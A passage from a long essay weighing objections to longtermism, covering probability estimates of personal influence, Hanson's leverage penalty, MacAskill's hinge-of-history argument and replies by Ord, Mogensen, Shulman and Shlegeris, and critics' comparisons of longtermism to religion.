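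The critic then put the chance that Yudkowsky would play a critical role in his safe AI project at less than 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. Another participant replied with a rough calculation, which assumed a 10 per cent chance that people can build general AI within a few decades, a 1 per cent chance that a brilliant team could then build a safe one first, and a 10 per cent chance that Yudkowsky could assemble such a team. The product is 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000.

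The critic need not accept this calculation for it to affect his estimate. If he is 90 per cent confident in a model that gives 10⁻⁹, but gives a 10 per cent chance to the one that gives 10⁻⁴, his overall probability is

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

or about one in 100,000. To stay below one in a billion, he would have to give the rough calculation less than one chance in 100,000 of being right.

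The critic answered that similar remarks could justify nearly anything. This is partly right, because the inputs are guesses, and anyone can invent a generous model and insist that we give it a 10% chance of being right. But the argument he was answering does not depend on 10⁻⁵ being correct. It shows that a person must be very sure of his reasoning to say "one in a billion", and the critic had not yet explained his. One commenter found it ironic that he had made such an overconfident estimate just after criticising Yudkowsky for overconfidence.

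In *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, the critic later explained that he had meant his number as the chance that Yudkowsky and at most a dozen collaborators would build safe AI by themselves. He had not meant to include Yudkowsky's advocacy, which he thought might be valuable. This narrower claim is easier to defend, and he agreed that he should have given his reasons before the number.

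### Suspicious convergence

Gregory Lewis describes a sign of bias that observers can notice without knowing anyone's motives. In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016), he imagines Oliver, who says that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When his friend Eleanor replies that she cares mainly about human welfare, Oliver says that giving to the opera is the best way to promote that too.

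Lewis accepts that what is good for the arts is often fairly good for human welfare, but the best option for one purpose is rarely the best for another. People who run fast also tend to throw well, yet the fastest runner is seldom the best thrower. Elite athletes train for one event at the expense of the other, and there are so many other good runners that one of them will probably throw better. It is less surprising for one option to be best for both purposes if there are few options or the purposes are very closely related.

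The same worry applies to someone who loved philosophy before she heard of existential risk, and who now concludes that philosophy is also the best way for her to protect the far future. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that it really is. If it is, she will reach this conclusion with probability 0.9. If it is not, her attachment to philosophy will lead her to the same conclusion with probability 0.4. The chance that she is right is

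(0.05 × 0.9)/(0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.4),

or about 11 per cent. Her opinion has doubled the chance, but she is still probably wrong. She could reply that the 5 per cent is too low, since she is already good at philosophy and would have to learn another job from the beginning.

Lewis mostly had in mind effective altruists who accept that the far future matters overwhelmingly, then decide that the poverty or animal charities they already supported are also the best way to improve it. They say it is hard to know what will help the far future, but they do not show that their own charities' long-run effects are any less speculative. Lewis could not think of good examples among people who work directly on the far future. He thought this was probably due to his own bias or to how few people such esoteric causes attract. Those causes now offer many more jobs, so more people have a career to defend.

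He advises people to watch for this in themselves. Someone who accepts a new view about what matters most should expect it to change where she gives or works. If it changes only the reasons she offers for what she was already doing, she should be suspicious. Many of the people Wiblin describes pass this test, since they changed causes when they became worried about AI.

Lewis also thinks that Eleanor should usually keep talking to Oliver, presume good faith and discuss his arguments on their merits. She may have misjudged him, and a biased person can still know useful things. If she accuses him of bias, he can easily accuse her in return.

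Oliver might say that people who work in opera know more about its benefits. Lewis suggests some ways to tell this kind of knowledge from bias. One could check whether insiders judge related questions better than outsiders do, or whether the best thinkers tend to move towards the opera or away from it, or compare people who came to the opera first with people who began by thinking about human welfare. Researchers could do the same for longtermism. If effective altruists who started with global poverty were much less convinced by the case for AI safety than those who started with AI, bias on one side or the other would be a likely explanation.

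### The critics' interests

Critics of longtermism have interests too. A person who has given to famine relief for years may not want to hear that her donations do comparatively negligible good, and an AI executive may prefer to think that talk of extinction is nonsense. *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, another of the 2010 posts, describes how people can gain a sense of status just by believing that they know something important. On this account, someone who thinks the official story of the 11 September attacks is a lie can feel that he has discovered a great secret that everyone else is too complacent to see. A longtermist might feel this way about extinction, as might a critic about longtermists.

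Bayes' rule applies to the critics as well as the flattered researchers. If critics would reject the claim about AI with probability 0.9 when it is false and 0.8 when it is true, their rejection divides the odds that it is true by 1.125. This exactly cancels the researchers' endorsement, so the reader's probability returns to 20 per cent and the reader has to look at the arguments.

Saying that self-interest distorts everyone's moral opinions does not help the critics, because the belief that famine relief matters more than AI safety would then be equally suspect. Kahane similarly argues that a philosopher who uses evolution's influence to discredit particular moral beliefs cannot also accept the broader argument that it discredits all of them. To support the flattery charge, critics therefore need evidence that longtermists are more biased than other people, and the surveys of effective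 altruists do not provide it.

### Ways to reduce the bias

One commenter thought bias was especially hard to correct for people whose cause lies far in the future and depends heavily on speculation, because they have "no fixed point to look at when countering one's own biases". Nobody can count the extinctions that researchers prevent the way a tuberculosis charity can count the patients it cures.

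Forecasts can provide some checks. Researchers could state in advance how likely they think an AI system is to be able to do a certain job by a certain date, for example, and someone else could score their forecasts. A common method, the Brier score, takes the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who says 90 per cent gets a penalty of 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Someone who says 60 per cent gets 0.16 or 0.36. People who exaggerate their confidence will therefore do badly over many forecasts.

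If researchers built up a good forecasting record, readers would have reason to think them less likely to endorse false claims, and could give their opinions more weight. But the record could not include a correct forecast of extinction, because nobody would be left to score it. It would mostly cover AI's progress over a few years, and a person can be right about how fast AI will improve but wrong about whether it will kill everyone.

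Outside reviewers could help with the estimates that forecasts cannot test. Ideally, they would understand AI but have no career or reputation at stake in the answer. Such people are hard to find, because many of those who know most about the risk work on it. A funder could pay a team to look for reasons why the risk is small, and guarantee the team's income whatever it concluded.

Critics need outside review as well. *The Importance of Self-Doubt* was one of the posts its author published before he had long discussions with Carl Shulman, a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute. He then realised that he had misunderstood some of what the institute did, and he concluded that critics should show their drafts to a supporter of the group they are criticising.

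Reviewers would be most useful if they concentrated on the judgements that most affect the argument's conclusion. For example, on Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate of the future population, bednets would be a better use of money than AI safety if reviewers found that the two philosophers had overestimated the effect of the AI spending by a factor of more than 4,000.

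## How likely is it that we are among the most influential people ever?

A critic can doubt that a thousand people will determine the fate of trillions without thinking that the thousand are vain. If trillions of people are still to come, almost all of them will have ordinary influence, and very few can decide what happens to the rest. Anyone who seems to be one of those few should ask how likely that would have seemed before she had any evidence. Critics who raise this version of the concentration objection accept that future people matter and that there may be an enormous number of them. Longtermists have done much of the work on this objection.

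### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a simple answer to Pascal's mugging, a case in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff seems to oblige you to do something absurd. In a population of N people, at most a handful can be solely responsible for the fate of all the others. Someone who knows only that she is one of the N should therefore put the chance that she has this responsibility at about 1 in N. Yudkowsky, who examined the idea at length in 2013, called it a leverage penalty.

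The penalty grows as fast as the payoff does. Before she has any evidence, the expected value of her position is

N × 1/N = 1 life,

whether N is a million or 10⁵⁰. Suppose she then finds evidence that is 1,000 times more likely if she has the influence than if she does not. Her probability rises to roughly 1,000/N, and the expected value to about 1,000 lives. As long as the evidence is weak compared with N, only its strength matters, and imagining a larger future adds nothing.

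Suppose someone starts with odds of one in 10⁵⁰ that she can affect 10⁵⁰ lives. To think it as likely as not, she needs evidence that multiplies those odds by 10⁵⁰. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, and 2¹⁶⁶ is about 10⁵⁰, so she needs about 166 bits. Ordinary observation can provide that much evidence. Any particular sequence of 166 coin tosses has a prior probability of about one in 10⁵⁰, yet someone who watches the tosses and writes them down will rightly believe that the sequence she recorded occurred.

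Yudkowsky did a similar calculation for humanity as a whole. He supposed that the universe could hold 10⁸⁰ centuries of life and that about 10¹¹ people have lived so far. He put the prior chance of being one of these early people, with the whole future depending on them, at around 10⁻⁶⁸, which takes 226 bits of evidence to overcome. But our eyes send the brain about a million bits a second. If we take our experience at face value, hardly anyone except early inhabitants of Earth sees rooms like ours, so looking around one gives us enough evidence that we are early. If 10,000 of the 10¹¹ make a major contribution to saving the future, being one of them takes only another 23 bits. Most of the improbability lies in being an early human at all, which everyone alive today shares.

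Evidence of this kind shows the researcher who she is, but not that people in her position have any influence. Her contract proves that she works on AI safety, but not that the work protects anybody. The penalty doesn't count against the theory that early people decide the fate of later ones. It means only that, if the theory is true, few people will find themselves early.

It also need not give different people very different answers. If the researcher must start from 1 in N because the influence would be hers, her neighbour, who has none, should also start from a low figure for the same claim. The neighbour's position would be unusual too, since very few people in a population of 10⁵⁰ live next door to someone who helps decide its fate.

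Yudkowsky's main worry was about much larger numbers. He imagined a physicist who finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit everything astronomers have observed. The equations also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex of people, which is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. Under the penalty, the prior chance that we can affect so many people is about one in a googolplex. Overcoming that prior would require more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence, far more than anyone could take in over a lifetime. We would have to reject the equations however well they fitted the data, merely because they made us important, which seems a bad way to do physics.

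He accepted the penalty anyway, with reservations. One can easily describe worlds whose populations grow much faster than their probabilities shrink, and he saw no way to make the expected values add up to a finite total without a rule of this kind. He also liked that people who followed it would respond in proportion to their evidence. But it bothered him that they might have to act on a claim they still officially considered almost impossible. If he ever met strong evidence for something he had given a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, he would conclude that he had chosen the wrong prior. He called the problem wide open and thought it was probably a bad idea to apply his reasoning to real charities that work on existential risk.

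He did not think the penalty should make people modest. A researcher who dismisses every sign of her own importance as a delusion can never find out if she really is important.

### MacAskill's argument from priors

MacAskill's paper on the hinge of history, published in its final form in 2022, gives the fullest argument that we are probably not among the most influential people ever. The hinge of history hypothesis is that we live at the most influential time in history. MacAskill measures a time's influence by how much good a person can expect to do by spending a unit of resources directly instead of investing it. Investing includes recruiting more altruists as well as saving money. Influence also depends on knowledge. A hunter-gatherer who had a chance to shape the whole human future but could not have known it lived at a pivotal time but was not influential.

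MacAskill tests the claim that we are among the very most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live. He mentions two views that might support it, the time of perils and value lock-in. Value lock-in is the view that people will soon invent a technology, most likely superintelligent AI, that lets whoever controls it preserve their values indefinitely. If so, nearly everything about the future depends on the few decades we are living in.

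To set a prior, he uses the self-sampling assumption, which tells a person with no other information to reason as if she were a random pick from everyone in her world. By this rule, the chance that a given Scot is one of the 100 funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million. MacAskill then supposes that humans settle one star in a thousand in the Milky Way, which gives 10⁸ stars. With 10¹⁶ people living around each of them over time, a trillion trillion people are still to come. The chance of being among the million most influential is

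10⁶/10²⁴ = 10⁻¹⁸,

or one in a million trillion, about the chance of dealing three royal flushes in a row from a well-shuffled pack. Even with only a hundred trillion people to come, it is one in a hundred million.

The exact order of a shuffled pack of cards is very improbable, about one in 10⁶⁸, but we have no reason to doubt our eyes when someone deals it out. If the cards come out in perfect order, from the two of clubs upwards, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. A shuffle is as likely to produce that order as any other, but the order is much more likely if the pack was never shuffled. MacAskill calls such results "fishy". If we seem to be among the most influential people ever, the alternative explanation is that we have reasoned badly.

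MacAskill sees several ways we could wrongly conclude that we are among the most influential people ever. Current events are more vivid to us than events in other centuries. People who want the world to take extinction more seriously, including MacAskill himself, tend to collect arguments for doing so. Others have made similar claims. In ancient China, the philosopher Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to unify the world, calling it "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

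In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, an earlier version written for a web forum, MacAskill (2019) roughly estimated the risk of a false alarm. If this were the most influential century, we would almost certainly have evidence that seemed to show it. If it were not, he guessed, we would still have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing such evidence, since people at the birth of Christianity or during the Reformation could have found some too. The evidence therefore multiplies the odds by 100, which raises a prior of one in 100,000 to about one in 1,000. His final estimate was between 0.1 and 1 per cent, though he said these figures felt made-up and unstable.

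In the final paper, MacAskill argues that raising the probability that we are among the most influential people ever from one in a hundred million to one in ten would require evidence that multiplies the odds by ten million. A well-run clinical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance multiplies the odds of its hypothesis by around three. The arguments for the time of perils and value lock-in are informal and mostly about things that have not happened, so he does not see how they could be millions of times stronger than the evidence from such a trial.

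The comparison with a trial is a little unfair, because everyday evidence can be much stronger. A lottery winner can reasonably believe she has won, despite odds of a hundred million to one against it, once she has checked her ticket. But that evidence is strong because checking a ticket hardly ever goes wrong, whereas predictions about the effects of new technology are often wrong.

MacAskill accepts that the present is unusual in some relevant ways. Humanity lives on one planet, where a single disaster could reach everyone and almost anyone can communicate with anyone else. There are few of us compared with the population of a settled galaxy, so a given sum of money is a larger share of total resources. The world economy is also growing at a rate that cannot last. If it grew at 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. If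 certain technologies will decide the future, we are more likely to invent them while progress is fast. MacAskill thinks these features should raise the probability that we are among the most influential people ever well above the prior. But most of them will probably also be true of the next few centuries, so they give us little reason to think that we are more influential than the people who will live then.

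### Leaving it to later people

MacAskill remains a longtermist despite these arguments, and he concludes that people who want to help the far future should generally invest their resources and leave them to someone better placed to use them. At a real return of 5 per cent a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If the return is one percentage point higher than economic growth, the investment's share of the world economy grows sevenfold over that time.

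In the 2019 version he explained how strong longtermism could be true even if we are not living at the hinge of history. Because the stakes are so large, a 0.1 per cent chance that we are might be enough to make work on preventing extinction better than anything with short-term benefits. Even if nobody could usefully influence the far future today, longtermists could save money for those who will be able to. The concentration objection would then shift from today's researchers, who would matter less, to whoever spends the money at the real hinge, who would matter even more.

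MacAskill's other main reason for waiting is that influence seems to have been rising. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, that there were werewolves in Belgium and that slavery was natural. He knew nothing of the danger from asteroids and could have done nothing about it. MacAskill thinks that if this European had wanted to help the distant future, he should have left his money to us. He thinks we should likewise leave ours to our descendants, who will probably know much more than we do. He lists several things we still don't understand, including how a civilisation recovers from a major disaster and how to value tiny chances of enormous benefits.

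In the comments on the 2019 version, Carl Shulman replied that people had recognised some of today's dangers long ago. Alan Turing and John von Neumann discussed the prospect of machines as intelligent as people, and forward-looking people worried about germ warfare early in the twentieth century. Shulman thought 1960 might have been a much better time than the present for one more altruist to work on existential risk, because founding a field usually does more good than making an established one 1 per cent larger. MacAskill accepted that he had probably been wrong to say that nobody a few decades earlier would have thought of the risks from AI and synthetic biology. In the final paper, he says that such risks were knowable by then, but still argues that we are better placed to do something about them.

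Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, points out that a rising trend in influence does not show that a donor should wait. Suppose that $100 did one unit of good in 1900 and does ten today, whether spent directly or invested. By MacAskill's measure, influence has risen tenfold, but today's donor has no reason to prefer investing. To show that she should wait, MacAskill would have to compare direct spending with investing at each date, which he does not do.

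Mogensen also finds it unclear what counts as investing. Spending time recruiting altruists counts, but improving a society's values apparently does not. If investing meant doing anything for the sake of a distant benefit, nearly all longtermist work would be investment, and there would be no choice left to make. The role of knowledge is puzzling too. MacAskill says we should judge past people's opportunities by our own probabilities. By that standard, the European's ignorance did not reduce the good he could have done, only the chance that he would choose to do it. Mogensen suggests asking instead how much good people in 1600 would have done if they had tried to do the most good. They would choose by their own beliefs, and we would judge the result by ours.

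Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, made a simpler objection to waiting. If money grows exponentially for centuries, people who save early can do far more good than almost anybody born later. Someone who doubts that she lives at the hinge of history because it would make her too special should, for the same reason, doubt that she can do so much good by saving.

### An average that goes wrong

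The priors argument has a more technical problem, which depends on the exact form of the self-sampling assumption. As Mogensen states it, if I know that m of the n people in my reference class (the people I might have turned out to be) have some property, my prior probability of having it should be m/n. If I am one of 20 guests at a party and the host secretly admires four of us, the chance that I am one of the four is 4/20, and the chance that I am the guest the host admires most is 1/20.

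We know how many guests are at the party, but not how many people will live in the future. Let N be the number of people alive now or still to come, in millions, so that a person's chance of being among the million most influential is 1/n if N turns out to be n. Her overall probability is the average of these chances, each weighted by how likely that population is:

Σ Pr(N = n) × 1/n = E(1/N).

This is the expected value of 1/N, or E(1/N), which can be very different from one divided by the expected population, 1/E(N). The possibility of a small population has little effect on E(N) but can dominate E(1/N).

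Mogensen considers a 10 per cent chance that the present generation, which he puts at 7.7 billion people, is the last. Suppose that otherwise a trillion trillion people will follow. In millions, the two populations are 7,700 and 10¹⁸. Then

1/E(N) ≈ 1/(0.9 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 10⁻¹⁸,

E(1/N) = 0.1/7,700 + 0.9/10¹⁸ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁵.

The correct prior is about one in 77,000, which is thirteen orders of magnitude higher than MacAskill's one in a million trillion. Sixteen bits of evidence are enough to overcome it, compared with 60 for MacAskill's.

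MacAskill made something like this mistake in his 2019 version. He gave civilisation a 0.01 per cent chance of lasting a trillion years, calculated an expected lifespan of a million centuries, and took one in a million as the prior. In March 2020 he added a correction, explaining that he had meant that if civilisation lasts for n centuries, the chance that ours is the most influential is 1/n. He was concerned only with the combined claim that we live at the hinge and have an enormous future ahead of us. The first term of Mogensen's sum covers the case in which nobody follows us, so only the second term, which is still about 10⁻¹⁸, counts towards this claim.

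Mogensen thinks this changes the subject. If we knew MacAskill's combined claim was true, we would know that humanity was going to survive, and preventing its extinction would not be urgent. Parfit used "the hinge of history" to mean almost the opposite, a dangerous period that humanity will survive only if it acts wisely. Someone can believe we live in such a period and also think it quite likely that we will fail.

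Counting the people who have already lived does not support MacAskill's argument either. There have been at least 100 billion of them, so the prior chance of being among the million most influential people so far is at most one in 100,000. But donors cannot give money to people in the past, and MacAskill himself thinks we are more influential than anyone before us.

### Being early

In a long exchange with MacAskill under the 2019 version, Ord rejected the idea that every century should start with an equal chance. Extinction and a permanent lock-in of values can each happen only once. If one happens early, it prevents the other from happening later, so the chance that a given century contains the decisive event should fall as we look further ahead.

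Ord used Laplace's rule of succession, which applies to an event with a constant but unknown chance of occurring in each period. If the event has not occurred in n periods, its chance of occurring in the next is 1/(n + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is about one in 2,000. Ord preferred to count lives instead of years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which makes the chance about one in 20. A slightly different prior gives one in 40.

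MacAskill had several objections to the rule. Under it, the first human would have had to give herself a 50 per cent chance of being the strongest person ever, even if she knew that billions of people would follow. The answer also depends on whether we start counting from the first mammals, the first farmers or the first computers. And the chances do not add up to one, though someone must be the most influential. If there are only ever three people, the rule gives them chances of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12, a total of 3/4.

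Ord replied that he would use the rule only for events that rule out later ones, not for strength or beauty. Such an event may never happen, so the chances needn't add up to one. He admitted that when we count in centuries, the rule gives only one chance in 2,001 that nothing decisive would have happened by now. But he didn't need his own prior to be exactly right. He thought MacAskill's prior "proves too much", because it implies that there is almost no chance of extinction or permanent lock-in next century, and that no ordinary evidence could change this. It would be surprising if we could rule out a nuclear or biological catastrophe just by thinking about how many people might live after us.

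Shlegeris accepted that there is something fishy about our position, but thought this was because we live so early in human history. If about a tenth of all the people who have ever lived are alive today, living in the most influential century is only ten times as surprising as being among the first hundred billion people. Since we all already believe that we are among the first hundred billion, we need good evidence, but not miraculous evidence, to believe that our century is the most influential. He also thought it reasonable to expect early times to be influential, partly because everyone still lives on one planet.

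He thought the argument from priors should mainly make us doubt that we are early. There may not be many people to come, in which case we are not especially early. Inferring a short future in this way is called the doomsday argument, and it is controversial. MacAskill avoids it by adding the self-indication assumption, which gives worlds with more people a higher prior probability because they contain more people one could have been. This exactly offsets the doomsday argument, but it leaves open whether the early people in a large world have any special influence.

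### If we are in a simulation

We might also be wrong about being early, because we could be living in a computer simulation of an earlier age. MacAskill used this possibility as another argument in 2019. Our descendants might run detailed simulations of their history, and would probably simulate its decisive moments most often, as historians write more about the industrial revolution than about fourth-century Indonesia. People who seem to live at a decisive moment would then be especially likely to be simulated. Their world might end when the simulation did, and preventing a disaster inside it might not increase the total number of lives, since whoever ran the simulation could start another. So the more important our time looks, the less we may be able to do. MacAskill did not put much weight on this, and thought it more likely that the arguments for our importance were not very good.

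Shulman replied with an example. Suppose that people at the hinge of history can influence 10⁶⁰ future lives and their descendants simulate them 10⁵⁰ times, while people at an ordinary time can influence 10⁵⁵ lives and are simulated 10⁴² times. Someone who seems to be at the hinge has about one chance in 10⁵⁰ of being the original rather than a simulation, so she can expect to influence 10⁶⁰/10⁵⁰, or 10¹⁰, lives. Someone who seems to be at the ordinary time can expect to influence 10⁵⁵/10⁴², or 10¹³, lives, so by this count the ordinary person matters more.

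But the original and her copies have the same evidence and will presumably make the same choice. If the researcher thinks of herself as choosing for all of them, her decision affects 10⁶⁰ lives, compared with 10⁵⁵ for the other, and the simulations hardly matter. Shulman used this second method. He accepted that the result might change if there were so many simulated people that most of the value in history lay in their lives. Another commenter observed that the choice between the two methods depends on one's decision theory, and philosophers disagree about decision theory.

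### Ten billion lives or one?

In the running example, each researcher lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million, which is worth ten billion lives if 10¹⁶ people are still to come. Suppose that she can do this only if she is among the million most influential people. With MacAskill's prior, the chance of that is 10⁶/10¹⁶, or 10⁻¹⁰, and her expected contribution is

10⁻¹⁰ × 10¹⁰ = 1 life.

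As with Hanson's penalty, she would save one life in expectation before counting the evidence, whatever the size of the future population. If the evidence multiplies the odds by 100, as MacAskill guessed in 2019, she saves about 100 lives. That is slightly more than the 80 saved by the donor who gives to bednets, and no other argument in the debate brings the two figures so close.

It does so only if we accept the prior. If we use Ord's chance of one in 20, and people like her can affect the decisive event, she saves an expected 500 million lives. With the prior from Mogensen's example, the answer depends on why the present generation might be the last. If nothing could prevent the disaster, she can save nobody from it, however influential she is compared with other people. If people could have prevented it, they stood to save the whole future of 10¹⁶ lives, and one chance in 77,000 of saving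 ten billion is worth about 130,000 lives.

She cannot decide which of these figures to use from priors alone. She and her critics also have to know how dangerous this century is and whether anyone can make it safer. A critic who insists on MacAskill's prior must be extremely confident that our century is not special, and Ord showed that another reasonable-looking prior gives a very different answer. But a longtermist who says her evidence is strong enough has to explain why arguments like hers would not have persuaded people in many other centuries.

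### MacAskill's later view

MacAskill has since become much more willing to treat the present as critical. In 2025 he appeared on the 80,000 Hours podcast, and one section of the transcript is headed "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history". By then he thought humanity was entering one of the most critical periods in its history, and that decisions in the next few years might affect what happens millions of years from now.

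In *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to speed up research could compress a century of technological progress into a much shorter time. This could bring new weapons, AI-enabled dictatorships and digital beings with moral claims. They say "we should be preparing, now", because people cannot always leave these problems to future AI systems. Their proposals include spreading data centres across several democratic countries so that no small group gains too much power. MacAskill's website describes his current work as preparation for artificial general intelligence.

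The change partly extends his earlier view. In 2022 he thought that rapid technological progress was the best reason to consider our time unusually influential, and he now expects progress to become much faster. If he is right, a fund that waits 200 years for wiser trustees may miss the period when its money would have done the most good. He is still interested in when effort counts most, and Forethought, the research group where he works, lists a January 2026 paper by him and Mia Taylor called *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*.

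His change of mind is some evidence that the case for our importance has become stronger, since he had argued against it in print. But it does not refute his earlier warning that people who think they live at the hinge of history have probably reasoned badly, and that warning now applies to him too.

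## Is longtermism like a religion, and would it matter?

In earlier centuries, many of those who thought they were living at the decisive moment in history had religious reasons. The first Christians expected Jesus to return soon, and groups of believers have expected his return in their own lifetimes ever since. Some longtermists describe the present as a dangerous period that could lead either to extinction or to an enormous, happy future, and some critics see them as the latest of these groups.

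In the 2021 Current Affairs essay *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, Torres calls longtermism "akin to a secular religion" and accuses longtermists of worshipping "future value". Torres also quotes an insider, the Future of Humanity Institute historian Thomas Moynihan, who had written approvingly of a "secularised doctrine of salvation".

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski made a similar comparison in a 2016 talk, published on Idle Words as *Superintelligence*, before longtermism had its name. He attacked a prediction about machines, which he called "Religion 2.0". Torres attacks the prediction, the moral view and the community together. But people can fear AI without being longtermists, and some of the religious parallels fit such people much better than they fit a philosopher who accepts Greaves and MacAskill's argument.

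### Doom and paradise

Cegłowski says that people who fear superintelligence imagine a machine with all the attributes of God. It would know everything and be able to do anything, and it would be either benevolent or a devil with us at its mercy. He argues that because they expect to build this being, they don't have to start by believing it exists, so even committed atheists can enjoy the comforts of faith.

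Torres compares the arrival of a "friendly" superintelligence to the Rapture, when some Christians believe Jesus will take the faithful to heaven. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has given large sums to the field, said in 2021 that if people get AI right, all the other risks become much more manageable. Torres calls this an almost literal *deus ex machina*, the god whom ancient playwrights lowered onto the stage to resolve the plot.

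Scholars of religion have also explored the parallel. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci compared popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He found that both express dissatisfaction with earthly life and promise a perfect new world, with new bodies fit to live in it. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* compares fears of superintelligence to the story of Gog and Magog, the enemies whose coming, in Jewish tradition, leads to the messianic redemption. Both involve an ultimate crisis that decides everything.

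*Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) traces the idea of a technological singularity, a point at which progress becomes so fast that human and machine intelligence merge. The mathematician Jack Good described self-improving machines in the 1960s. By the end of the 1980s, Kurzweil, Moravec and the novelist Vernor Vinge had turned his idea into a vision of the end of the present age, which their detractors call "the rapture of the geeks".

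Kurzweil and Moravec fit this description quite well, since they say the transformation is coming. Longtermists fit it less well. The passage Torres quotes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes what a friendly AI could do, such as removing nearly all the danger from asteroids and volcanoes, but much of the book is about how hard it would be to make an AI friendly. Ord gives a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe from AI and one in 1,000 from climate change, whereas people who believe in the Rapture do not usually give odds. Greaves and MacAskill also apply their argument to asteroids and pandemics, where they don't expect a machine to save anyone.

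### Who gets the reward?

Cegłowski counts four ways a superintelligence might make people immortal. It could keep their bodies young with tiny machines, or scan their brains, even frozen ones, and run the scans on a computer. It could reconstruct the dead from records and other people's memories of them. Or, if we already live in a simulation, whoever runs it might agree to restore us from a backup. He asks what other belief system offers so many kinds of "scientifically proven immortality". The list is partly a joke, but he thinks arguments about superintelligence appeal to religious instincts, which makes them hard to give up once people accept them.

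Longtermists sometimes write about the far future in language that suits Torres's case. Ord calls humanity's potential "vast and glorious", and Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" describes "the pulsing ecstasy of love". Torres thinks such phrases could have come from scripture.

But longtermism does not offer its followers any of this. In the earlier example, nearly all of the 10¹⁶ people the researchers hope to protect will be born long after the researchers are dead. A researcher cannot earn a place among them by her work or her faith. If humanity survives, the descendants of people who thought she was a crank will benefit too, and few of them will have heard of her. Most kinds of Christianity, by contrast, promise something to the believer herself.

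This reply does not cover everyone Cegłowski has in mind. A researcher who expects superintelligence within 20 years may hope that it will cure ageing in time for her, and this hope could affect her judgement as much as a belief in heaven would. But the hope is for her own life, and she could have it even if she cared nothing for the far future. It comes from predictions about AI rather than from longtermism, which contributes the astronomical number of beneficiaries. Critics who combine the two describe a doctrine more like a religion than either is alone, though some people do believe both.

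Torres sees another religious pattern in how longtermists calculate expected value. Some physicists have speculated that a civilisation could escape the death of our universe by moving to a neighbouring one, perhaps repeatedly, so the number of future people might be infinite. Any chance of an infinite population, however small, has infinite expected value. In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres therefore argues that longtermists are offering a version of Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that a chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes it worth believing in God.

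Infinite values are a real problem for expected value calculations. Two actions that each have some chance of bringing about infinite value come out equal, even if one is a thousand times more likely to work, so the calculation can't be used to choose between them. But this is poor evidence that longtermists think like Pascal, because Torres's own complaint is that they use finite numbers such as 10⁵⁴ when they should use infinity.

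### Heroes, duties and dissent

Cegłowski thinks the religion produces a "comic-book ethics" in which a few lone heroes save the world by being clever. He says his industry is full of rich men who think they are Batman, and that none of them wants to be Robin. Rao (2021), in *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, finds "anthropic narcissism" in how often the people who worry most about superintelligence are described as the smartest. This is the flattery charge again, with a religious parallel, since many religions have a chosen people or an elect. But God usually does the choosing in those religions, whereas anyone with suitable skills can apply to work on AI safety, and a longtermist would be glad if the whole world joined in.

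Longtermism's duties also look like religious ones. Cegłowski observes that believers must act at once because the fate of the world is in the balance, "and of course, they need money!" Effective altruists encourage people to give a tenth of their income, the same share as the traditional tithe. But famine charities also make urgent appeals for money, and nobody thinks this makes famine relief a religion.

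Cegłowski's comparison with communism, in the same talk, is more damaging. He says that people under communism heard "the same exact arguments" about why they could not have basic comforts, because the state had to fix the world before happiness could trickle down to everyday life. He thinks that longtermist arguments let a rich industry ignore the poor people who live near it in California. Unlike the comparison with the promise of heaven, this one fits strong longtermism, which weighs the needs of living people against a far larger future good. Longtermists have no power to ration anyone's food, but a donor who accepts the view may well give less to the poor.

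As for revered texts and figures, Torres reports that someone at the Future of Humanity Institute called existential risk the most important concept ever invented, and says that longtermists defend it as "sacred dogma". But longtermist writings have not been shielded from criticism as scripture usually is. Ord and Shulman disputed MacAskill's paper on the hinge of history in public comments under its first version, and he changed the paper. Thorstad wrote much of his criticism while working at an Oxford institute that Greaves directed.

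Torres's evidence about how the community treats dissent is more serious. The Current Affairs essay reports that after Torres published a short critique of longtermism, three colleagues withdrew from joint projects under pressure from longtermists. It also tells the story of Simon Jenkins, an early effective altruist who criticised one of the movement's ideas in a Facebook group. Within an hour, he said, his post had disappeared and an employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism had phoned to tell him not to question the movement. Torres says several dozen others have told similar stories. David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom, has publicly agreed that effective altruists have intimidated and silenced people.

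Most of these stories are anonymous, and we know them through a critic who had fallen out with the community. The details also change slightly. In the later account, Torres says the three colleagues were afraid of angering other people, a fear they could have had without anyone pressuring them. But Jenkins and Pearce are named, and it would be unreasonable to dismiss the rest because the witnesses feared for their careers.

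Torres puts much of the blame on money. Torres says that effective altruists had $46.1 billion in committed funding, and that someone who questioned the whole framework, rather than a detail within it, could not expect a grant. This could be true even though the movement has welcomed some critics, such as Matthews and Srinivasan, since neither was asking it for a job. If Torres is right, readers should put less trust in the apparent agreement among longtermists, because some who disagree are keeping quiet. This applies whether or not the group is a religion, since junior scientists and party politicians also keep quiet to protect their careers.

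### The argument about quotations

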